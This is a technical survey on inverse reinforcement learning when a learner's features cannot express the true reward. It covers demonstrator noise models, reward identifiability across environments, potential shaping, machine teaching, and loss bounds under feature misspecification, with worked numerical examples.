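# Inverse reinforcement learning when the learner's features cannot express the true reward

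## Background: teaching a task to a learner that infers rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. A reward function gives each situation a number, higher for better, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer supplies the reward function and the program searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, named two uses for the inverse problem. A scientist may want to know what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising. Or an expert may want to teach a skill by demonstrating it, which is known as apprenticeship learning. In that case, the learner can infer only rewards that it is able to express, and the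 expert's reward may not be one of them. Most of the literature assumes that this problem does not arise.

### Driving as a decision process

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays off the kerb and away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could specify how to weight these goals against one another. Engineers had told them that the usual workaround was to tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

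The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the car is, where the other cars are), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the traffic. Three of its five actions steer it into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road on the left or the right.

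A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and the return of that sequence is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts a little over a third as much as a collision now. Traffic is partly random, so we compare policies by expected return, the average over everything that might happen. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. From here on, the true reward is the reward function by which the teacher judges behaviour.

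### Rewards as weighted sums

Learning a separate reward for every traffic situation would take an enormous number of demonstrations. The usual solution is a feature map φ, which gives each state a vector of k numbers, called features. The simulator had fifteen features, five for the lane the car was in (counting the two off-road strips) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where the vector w holds one weight per feature.

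This form makes the expected return simple. Define the feature expectations of a policy as μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ) | π], the expected discounted sum of the feature vectors along the way. Then

E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ) | π] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) | π]

= w · E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ) | π] = w·μ(π).

The first line substitutes the weighted sum for R. The second moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because w is the same at every step. A policy's return therefore depends on the policy only through k numbers, however complicated the policy is.

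One of Abbeel and Ng's five driving styles illustrates these vectors. An author drove "nicely" for two minutes, avoiding collisions and favouring the right lane, and the learner then produced its own policy. The table gives six of the fifteen features, scaled so that the lane entries can be read as shares of driving time.

| Feature | Demonstration | Learned policy | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
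| Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Off road, left | 0.0000 | 0.0004 | −0.0439 |
| Left lane | 0.1325 | 0.0904 | 0.0077 |
| Middle lane | 0.2033 | 0.2287 | 0.0078 |
| Right lane | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | 0.0318 |
| Off road, right | 0.0658 | 0.0764 | −0.0035 |

Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the results over these six features gives about 0.0214 for both the demonstration and the learned policy, even though the two drivers divide their time somewhat differently. The weights look sensible, with collisions lowest and the right lane highest, but Abbeel and Ng's theory doesn't guarantee anything about the weights. They also could not report how well the learned policy did by the true reward, because nobody had written that reward down.

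### What the learner assumes about the demonstrator

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the inference problem roughly as follows. A demonstrator computes a policy from an unknown reward function R, given the environment's transition probabilities, starting states and discount factor. An observer sees the policy and has to infer a reward as close to R as possible. In practice, the observer sees some trajectories rather than the whole policy. In either case, the observer can't infer anything about R from the behaviour without assuming something about how the demonstrator chooses actions based on reward.

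The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is always optimal. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q\*, so the learner can infer from each observed action that no alternative in that state was better.

People make mistakes, which this model does not allow for. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when demonstrations are imperfect, often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The second usual model is therefore a soft-optimal demonstrator, who takes better actions with higher probability instead of always taking the best one. In its Boltzmann form, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)). At β = 0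 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimality. At β = 1, an action whose Q\* is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the same idea to whole routes. In an environment without chance events, their model makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Its predictions can differ from those of the action-by-action model. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turning. The route model gives each a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model splits evenly at the first junction, giving the lone route a half and the other two a quarter each. In a related model for environments with chance events, maximal causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for spreading probability across actions. Skalse and Abate motivate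 it with a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster journey that goes wrong if one connection is missed.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose recorded trips covered more than 100,000 miles. They described roads by 22 features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On trips held back from training, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The action-by-action model reached 77.3%, a method that looks for weights under which the demonstrated route wins by a margin reached 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. These results are decent evidence that allowing for noise helps with real drivers, but weaker evidence for any exact form of the noise, since the path and action-by-action models differ by only 1.5 points. *Robots That Know What to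 Ask* (2026) loosens the assumption about noise further by giving each feature its own β, because a demonstrator may attend carefully to one aspect of a task and hardly at all to another.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

Instead of inferring a reward, a learner could copy the expert by recording which action the expert took in each state and fitting a function from states to actions. Abbeel and Ng observe that blindly repeating the expert's trajectory fails in highway driving because the traffic is different every time. A reward function still applies when the traffic changes, so the learner can optimise it again in a situation that nobody demonstrated.

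Abbeel and Ng measured the advantage of inferring a reward over copying the expert on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions of which only a few carried reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The copying program repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert, and acted at random elsewhere. The reward-inferring learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrated trajectories, while the copying program needed far more. The comparison favoured the reward-inferring learner, because it had one feature per region and Abbeel and Ng had built the true reward from exactly those features. The result therefore shows the advantage of inferring a reward when the learner's features can express it.

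*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the argument to learners that differ mildly from the demonstrator, for example because their version of the problem has additional states. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states the condition more carefully, saying that a learned reward transfers between scenarios that share a feature representation.

### Recovering the reward and recovering the policy

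Unlike the demonstrator described so far, a teacher chooses what to show. Machine teaching is the study of which examples a teacher should choose for a given learner, and several groups have applied it to inverse reinforcement learning. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) had a teacher choose each new demonstration based on the learner's current policy. In a car-driving simulator, their learner progressed much faster than with an uninformative teacher.

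Faster progress towards what, though? One possible goal is that the learner recovers the true reward. Another is that it ends with a good policy. Ramachandran and Amir, writing in 2007, treated these as separate tasks, and the difference is large. Many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal (a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal), so demonstrations alone seldom single out the true one. A good policy is easier to reach. Suppose the learner finds a policy π′ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the teacher's, and suppose the true weight vector w has length at most 1. Then

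|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π′)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π′)‖ ≤ ε,

and the learner's return is within ε of the teacher's. The bound holds for every such w, so the learner need not know which one is true. What it does require is that the true reward be a weighted sum of the features being matched.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly define success by policy. With w\* for the true weights, π\* for the teacher's optimal policy and π̂ for the policy that is optimal under the learner's inferred weights, the loss is

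w\*·(μ(π\*) − μ(π̂)),

the return that the learner gives up, as the teacher counts it. Their teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that keeps this loss below a chosen tolerance. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) sets a stricter standard, under which the inferred reward must have the same optimal policy as the target.

Here, a policy-matching teacher is one who wants the learner to end with a policy as good as the teacher's own, whether or not the learner finds the true reward. This is a sensible aim for many tasks. A passenger, for example, cares about how the car drives, not about its reward weights. But the reason for inferring a reward was to optimise it again elsewhere, and a learner that drives as well as the teacher on one road network can still have a reward that makes it drive badly on another. Skalse and Abate write mainly about recovering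 a person's real preferences, so they need the harder goal of finding the true reward.

### The assumption that the features are known

Nearly everything above depends on the true reward being representable, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features the learner has. Abbeel and Ng made this assumption in 2004, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still begins its treatment of the subject by assuming that a true reward of this form exists. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) allows the features to come from an engineer, a learning procedure or a language model, and then takes a set of candidate features as given.

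Brown and Niekum argue that assuming a reward linear in the features is not restrictive, because the features can be nonlinear functions of the state variables. This is mathematically correct. For example, suppose a driver minds speed only on a wet road, so the reward is −1 when the road is wet and the car is fast, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the learner has two features, "wet" and "fast", each 0 or 1. A wet road at low speed must earn 0, so the weight on "wet" must be 0. A dry road at high speed must also earn 0, so the weight on "fast" must be 0. With these weights, a wet road at high speed earns 0 instead of −1. Adding a third feature, the product of the first two, with weight −1 lets the learner represent the reward.

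The defence does not explain who adds the third feature. Whoever adds it must know, before any demonstration, that this driver cares about the combination.

Abbeel and Ng mention that any reward can be represented if every state and action has its own feature. But the learner then can't generalise, because a weight learned for one stretch of road doesn't apply to any other. It also needs more data, because the number of demonstrations that suffices for their guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features. The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 segments, and giving each its own feature instead of using the 22 would raise that number more than 13,000-fold. The bound is only a sufficient one, so fewer demonstrations could be enough, but in a problem of that size someone will still end up choosing a short list of features.

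The short list of features can easily be wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks that features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about". In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) give the example of a human driver teaching an autonomous car. The two are bound to differ, because the driver thinks about what a traffic scene means, while the car has distance sensors and cameras. Haug and colleagues note that earlier work on teaching such learners had assumed that the teacher knows all of the learner's features and that teacher and learner do not conflict.

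A policy-matching teacher who cannot rely on this must settle a series of questions, and each answer affects the later questions.

1. What could demonstrations reveal about the reward even if the features were perfect?
2. How much of the true reward lies outside the learner's features? (For one kind of learner, a number called the teaching risk measures this.)
3. Is the desired policy still teachable, given what is missing?
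4. What will this particular learner infer from a given set of demonstrations?
5. Which demonstrations should the teacher give? The teacher's own best behaviour may not be the best lesson.
6. How can the teacher, or the learner, notice that the features are inadequate?
7. Which features, or what richer form of reward, would repair the gap?
8. Can anyone safely reuse the learned reward in a different environment?

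## What demonstrations reveal even with perfect features

Even a learner that has every feature it needs and sees the demonstrator's whole policy, not just a few trajectories, usually can't work out the reward, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. How much those rewards differ depends mostly on how many environments the learner sees and what form the reward may take.

### A cone of rewards

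The consistent reward set is the set of all rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell described its shape in 2000, and Brown and Niekum restate their result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Let μ(s, a) be the feature expectations of an agent that starts in state s, takes action a, and follows the demonstrator's policy from then on. Its expected return is w·μ(s, a). If the demonstrator chooses a in state s, then for every other action b,

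w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

A policy is optimal exactly when deviating from it once never increases the return, so these inequalities contain everything we can learn about w from an optimal policy. Each inequality restricts w to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The vectors that satisfy all of them form a cone, so if w fits the behaviour, 2w does too.

Brown and Niekum illustrate the cone with a grid of six cells. The top left cell ends the task, and the reward depends only on whether a cell is white or grey.

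| Goal | Grey | White |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | White |

From the top right cell, the demonstrator goes around through the bottom row instead of crossing the grey cell. To put numbers on this, take γ = 0.9, let the goal pay nothing, and write w₁ for the white weight and w₂ for the grey weight. The two routes then return

through the grey cell: w₁ + 0.9w₂

around it: w₁ + 0.9w₁ + 0.81w₁ + 0.729w₁

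Going around is at least as good as taking the shortcut when w₂ ≤ 2.71w₁. The demonstrator also never loiters, which requires w₁ ≤ 0, and all the other inequalities follow from these two. With w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical, the consistent weights fill a wedge of about 20 degrees below the origin. One edge points straight down and the other passes through (−1, −2.71). Weights of (−1, −3) lie inside the wedge, but weights of (−1, −2) lie outside because they would make the shortcut worth taking.

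A demonstration that starts in the bottom middle cell reveals less. From there the goal is two steps away by either route, so avoiding the grey cell shows only that w₂ ≤ w₁ ≤ 0. The wedge of possible weights widens to 45 degrees and includes equal weights for the two colours. A teacher can therefore gain a lot by picking the right starting cell, as a later section discusses.

The zero reward sits at the tip of every such cone, since w = 0 turns each inequality into 0 ≥ 0, so more data can't rule it out. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can avoid this problem, because an agent with zero reward may behave exactly like an agent with a real goal. An algorithm that always recognised the zero reward would therefore sometimes misjudge the agent with the goal. They exclude the zero reward by definition.

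For a policy-matching teacher, most weights in the cone are good enough. Brown and Niekum state that any weights in the cone give a policy with no loss, as long as the reward is not constant. This is true inside the cone but not always on its edges. With weights (0, −1), white cells have zero reward, so wandering along the bottom row forever is as good as walking to the goal. If the true weights are (−1, −3), a learner who starts at the top right and wanders this way earns −10, while the demonstrator earns about −3.4.

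### Potential shaping

Many of the rewards that fit the same behaviour differ in one systematic way. Choose any function h that gives each state a number, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. This is potential shaping. Over a whole trajectory the additions come to

Σ γᵗ(γh(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)) = −h(s₀),

because every h(sₜ) after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. The return of every policy from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. For example, a driving instructor could pay a learner for each kilometre gained towards the destination and charge for each kilometre lost, suitably discounted, without changing which route is best.

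*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reports Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every environment. This guarantee can fail for a learner that stores its reward as a table over states and actions, because the term that shaping adds depends on the next state. The learner has to average that term over possible next states, using the transition probabilities of the environment where it learned. If the transitions then change, the stored average is out of date, so the added reward no longer cancels and the shaping can change which policy is optimal.

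### What a soft-optimal demonstrator adds

An always-optimal demonstrator shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more, because how often it takes each action depends on how much better or worse that action is than the others. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much one can learn about the reward from these frequencies.

Their demonstrator follows the maximal causal entropy model, and a number λ > 0 sets the size of its bonus for spreading probability across actions. (It plays the part of 1/β in the Boltzmann model, except that the demonstrator also counts future bonuses.) Let V(s) be the best achievable total of reward and bonus from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the total after taking action a first. Then

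Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms in the last line gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the first line and rearranging,

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner knows π, λ, γ and the transition probabilities. It does not know V. Could the policy rule out some choices of V? Cao and colleagues prove that it can't. Take any function v of the state and define a reward by R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Put this reward into the equation for V and try V = v. The terms in E[v(s′)] cancel, and what remains is

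λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s),

since the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the equation, and because γ is below 1 the equation has only one solution. The reward therefore produces the observed policy, whatever v was.

The rewards consistent with a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy π are thus λ log π plus any shaping term. This matches a count of the unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one value v(s) for each state.

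### Two rewards with the same policy

A small example shows how much the rewards consistent with the demonstrations can differ. There are two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "move" takes it to the other state. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the demonstrator moves out of A 80% of the time and stays in B 80% of the time. Setting v to 0 in both states gives the reward R₁, and setting v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10 gives R₂.

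| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| R₁ | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| R₂ | −1.61 | −9.22 | 0.78 | 8.39 |

Under R₁, staying in B earns a higher reward than leaving it. Under R₂, leaving B earns a much higher reward than staying, yet the demonstrator still stays 80% of the time, because B has a value of 10 and A has a value of 0. Adding the discounted value of the next state gives Q(B, stay) = 0.78 + 9 = 9.78 and Q(B, move) = 8.39. The difference is 1.39, which is log 4, so staying is four times as likely as moving. The demonstrator's choices depend on both the reward for an action and the value of the state it leads to, and a learner who sees only the choices can't separate the two.

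The choice between R₁ and R₂ does not matter in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for fixed transitions and discount factor, every reward consistent with a soft-optimal policy gives the same difference in return between any two policies. R₁ and R₂ therefore rank all policies identically, so even R₁, which is just the logarithm of the observed policy, is good enough for comparing policies in that environment.

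The difference between R₁ and R₂ matters as soon as the environment changes. Suppose the road between A and B closes, so both actions leave the agent where it is. The two actions then differ only in immediate reward. In B, an agent with R₁ still chooses "stay" 80% of the time, while an agent with R₂ chooses it about 0.05% of the time.

### Fixing the reward by convention

Economists who study repeated choices often settle the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, as in a well-known model of engine replacement that sets it to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that each convention in a wide class of this kind determines a unique reward, which standard software can compute. Let a₀ be an action that earns zero in every state. The method has three steps.

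1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. This estimates π.
2. Use regression to solve Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + γE[Q(s′, a₀)], which is the ordinary equation for evaluating the policy "always take a₀" when log π is the reward.
3. Set the reward to Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀).

If "stay" earns zero in the two-state example, the recovered reward is 13.86 for moving from A to B and −13.86 for moving back. This reward differs from both R₁ and R₂ but yields the same policy.

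The convention supplies information that behaviour could not, so the result is correct only if the convention is. If the true reward for staying in A is negative, the method returns a precise but wrong reward. The paper also allows a convention based on data. If separate records give the average outcome in each state under the demonstrator's own behaviour, such as patients' results under standard care, the learner can set the average reward in each state to match. This is much more reliable than a guess about inaction because the records measure the reward itself.

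### A second environment, another discount factor or a deadline

Watching the same demonstrator under different conditions can also separate reward from future value. Let π₁ and π₂ be soft-optimal policies for the same reward in two environments. The formula must hold in both, so for every state and action

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations without their policy terms hold only when at least one of the two value functions is constant. In that case, observing the policies in both environments determines the reward up to an added constant. No set of demonstrations can determine the constant, because adding the same amount to the reward in every state does not change the agent's behavior.

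The closed road gives such a pair with the original two states. In B, the log-odds of staying over moving on the closed road equal log 4 − 0.9(v(B) − v(A)), where v is the value function on the open road. If the demonstrator now stays 0.05% of the time, the log-odds are about −7.6, so v(B) − v(A) = 10 and the learner can reject R₁. If the demonstrator still stays 80% of the time, v(B) − v(A) = 0 and the learner can reject R₂.

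*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run before anyone gives a demonstration. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks these blocks for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. A grid of 100 cells also passed when the chance of a random slip was 20% in one version and 40% in the other.

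Changing only the discount factor can be enough, provided that the actions lead to sufficiently different states. Formally, the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, must have rank n − 1. It is hard to see how a teacher would arrange this, since people don't change their patience on request. A deadline is more practical. Cao and colleagues show that a demonstrator with a fixed number of steps left behaves differently as time runs out, which helps separate reward from future value much as a second environment does. If nothing follows the last step, only the immediate reward counts there. In the two-state example, watching two-step episodes that start in A would identify the reward up to a constant.

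These results hold only if the demonstrator has the same reward in both environments and follows the assumed form of noise. The learner must also know λ, because multiplying the reward, the values and λ by the same number leaves the demonstrator's action probabilities unchanged. Even a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can make an inadequate matrix look adequate. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for this error, based on the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close the equations are to having another solution. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this value must exceed about two and a half times the error in the transition matrices.

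### Variables that the demonstrator cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant, when the state includes a variable whose next value depends only on its own current value. Weather is one example. Suppose that a driver enjoys sunshine. The driver cannot change the weather, so the enjoyment adds the same amount to the return of every policy and does not affect the driving. Observing the driver in wetter and drier cities does not help, because the amount added is still the same for every policy within each city.

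One test used a model of company investment with 400 states, each combining a firm's capital with a productivity level that rises and falls on its own. For two versions of the model with different volatility, the test matrix had rank 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the reward.

For a policy-matching teacher, this failure is mild. A learner that never discovers that the driver likes sunshine can still drive perfectly. The omission matters only if the learner later gains some control over how much sunshine the driver gets, for example by choosing which city to drive in.

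### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh ask what happens when the learner can choose the environments, which so far have been given to it. They return to an always-optimal agent with one reward number per state, and they separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity covers the units and zero point of the reward. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same behaviour in every environment, so there is no need to tell them apart, and no experiment could. Experimental ambiguity arises because the agent never faced the relevant choice in a particular environment.

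An observer who sees an agent always walk to a cell x can't tell whether only x is rewarding or whether another cell y, on the way to x, also has a smaller reward. Moving the walls distinguishes the two explanations. If the agent goes to y when y is within 4 steps and x is at least 11 steps away, y has a reward, and the distances put bounds on its size relative to the reward at x.

If the learner can set the transition probabilities freely, it can recover the whole reward with a simple procedure. It first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to remain in, then repeats this with the preferred states until only the best is left. It finds the worst state in a similar way. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The learner adjusts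 α for each state until the agent is indifferent, which places the state on a scale from worst to best. Each experiment can include all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the learner needs fewer than 30 experiments.

Amin and Singh accept that a learner cannot realistically send a car to the best or worst place on the map with a chosen probability. They therefore also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed list of environments, and prove that always picking the one guaranteed to shrink the set of consistent rewards the most is close to the best strategy. Their experiments used mazes of 100 cells in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried the standard method on 100 single mazes with ten settings of its tuning parameter.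 Even the best combination of maze and setting misjudged some cell by more than 5 on average, so one maze can leave a learner unable to tell a cell with a reward from an empty one.

### Demonstrators who are never optimal

Sometimes a learner has several demonstrators, none of them an expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the consistent reward set to this case without assuming a particular form of noise. Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible, and the learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, so that ε has a fixed meaning. The constant reward still fits any demonstrations, so the learner needs another rule to choose from the set.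 Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor.

Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The set is guaranteed to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below the share of time they spend on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. This condition is demanding. If earlier demonstrations cover 200 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 10% of their time on new ones, the limit must be below 0.0005, though the rewards are also on a small scale because they sum to 1. The set can still shrink when the condition isn't met.

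Kim and colleagues also prove that, in two situations, the learner can recover rewards that make the ideal policy optimal or nearly optimal. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like an ideal demonstrator, and the demonstrators' limits are small. In the second, every demonstrator may be poor, but together they cover enough of the task that each badly wrong reward breaks at least one demonstrator's limit.

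One experiment tested poor demonstrators on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The score for each learned reward was how far the ideal policy fell short of the best policy under that reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it favours whatever the demonstrators do most often, and 19 out of 20 ignored any given portal. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew one arithmetic tool, and a small language model learned to score answers from their examples. It scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, up from 64% with one.

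The main weakness is the declared limit. A limit that is too loose leaves the set large, and one that is too strict excludes the true reward. When nobody knows the right value, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning it, starting loose and tightening gradually. This is sensible, but the guarantees apply only if the limit is correct.

### How features narrow the choice

Restricting the form of the reward is a cheaper way to reduce ambiguity than finding more environments or more demonstrators. Suppose that the reward depends on the state and not on the action, like the rewards w·φ(s) in the driving examples. The formula for R(s, a) must then give the same number for every action, so for any two actions a and b,

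λ(log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)) = γ(E[v(s′)|a] − E[v(s′)|b]).

How often the demonstrator chooses one action over another shows how much better its destination is. If these comparisons link all the states together, they fix the value function v up to a constant, and so also the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that when transitions are deterministic, this linking is necessary and sufficient for identifying the reward up to a constant. The states are not all linked, for example, on a road network where junctions and stretches of road strictly alternate. Adding c to the reward of every junction and subtracting c/γ from every stretch leaves all behaviour unchanged, because each addition cancels against the next subtraction after discounting.

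The condition holds in the two-state example. The choices in A and the choices in B both require 0.9(v(B) − v(A)) = log 4. Up to a constant, the only state-based reward that fits is 1.54 higher in B than in A. One demonstrator in one environment is therefore enough to identify it, whereas before there were infinitely many candidates.

Rolland and colleagues extend their test to any reward that is a weighted sum of d features. The unknowns are then two value functions and d weights, and the test matrix gains a column for each feature. Identifying the reward up to a constant requires the matrix to have rank 2n + d − 1. If no weighted sum of the features is constant, a rank of 2n + d identifies the reward exactly. In the investment model, the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, with weights 1, 1 and −1. The rank was 803, which equals 2n + d for n = 400 and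 d = 3, so the learner could recover the weights exactly. Without the features, the reward could not be identified from the same two demonstrators. The features made it identifiable because no weighted sum of them could represent a separate preference about productivity. Rolland and colleagues say that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify.

All of these results assume that the true reward is among the candidates. Cao and colleagues say that using features instead of states "does not significantly change the problem", which is reasonable only if the features can still express every reward that matters. Suppose the true reward in the two-state example is R₂, which depends on the action. The learner that considers only state-based rewards still concludes that B is better than A by 1.54. Its reward is the only candidate that reproduces the demonstrator's policy perfectly.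 But when the road closes, this learner is indifferent between staying and moving in B, while the demonstrator chooses "move" 99.95% of the time.

A demonstrator who stayed in B 60% of the time instead of 80% would have exposed the problem. The choices in B would then imply a difference in value of 0.45, while the choices in A would still imply 1.54, and no state-based reward could fit both. Giving the learner a separate feature for each combination of state and action would let it express the true reward, but R₁ and R₂ would then both be candidates again. Using fewer features makes the weights easier to identify but makes it less likely that any choice of weights gives the true reward.

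## Measuring what the learner's features miss

When no weighted sum of the learner's features equals the true reward, the teacher needs to know how much return the learner can lose as a result. The simplest measure of the mismatch is the largest error that the best weighted sum makes in any state. A more recent one, teaching risk, measures how much of the teacher's weights the learner's features miss. Each gives an upper limit on the return lost by a feature-matching learner, such as Abbeel and Ng's, which looks for a policy whose feature expectations, in the learner's own features, equal those of the demonstrations.

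### The largest error in any state

Choose the weights w that bring w·φ(s) as close as possible to the true reward R\*, and call what remains the residual ε(s):

R\*(s) = w·φ(s) + ε(s).

Abbeel and Ng remark that their learner's return then falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times the largest residual. They state this without a constant or a proof, but the argument is short. Suppose the learner has matched the teacher's feature expectations exactly. The weighted sum then contributes the same return to both policies, so only the residuals can make their returns differ. If no residual is larger than e in absolute value, the discounted residuals along any trajectory add up to something between −e/(1−γ) and e/(1−γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Therefore

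loss ≤ 2e/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99, the value in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, the bound is 200e. Returns also add up over many steps, so with rewards between −1 and 1, the best and worst possible returns are 200 apart. A residual of 0.05 can therefore lower the return by at most 5% of that range, and in this sense Abbeel and Ng's phrase "graceful degradation" is fair. The constant can't be much smaller. For example, two parking spaces might have identical features but true rewards of e and −e. If the teacher drives straight to the first and stays there, while the learner does the same in the second, the learner's return is 198e lower than the teacher's.

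Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound for a related algorithm that includes the same term, 2e/(1−γ), alongside the errors from limited data and approximate computation. Their algorithm allows only non-negative weights that add up to 1, because the designer declares in advance which features are good. This restriction lets the learner outperform a poor expert, but it can increase the residual. If the designer marks speed as good and the driver dislikes it, no permitted weight can express the dislike. Syed and Schapire remedy this by adding the negative of every feature, plus a feature that is always zero. The residual is then no larger than it would be with weights of either sign, but the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

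Later work has mostly kept the assumption that e is zero. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), for example, aims for a policy that performs well under every reward in a given class, and assumes that the true reward belongs to that class. If the true reward were only within e of the class, then by the argument above, the loss over a task of H steps would increase by at most 2eH.

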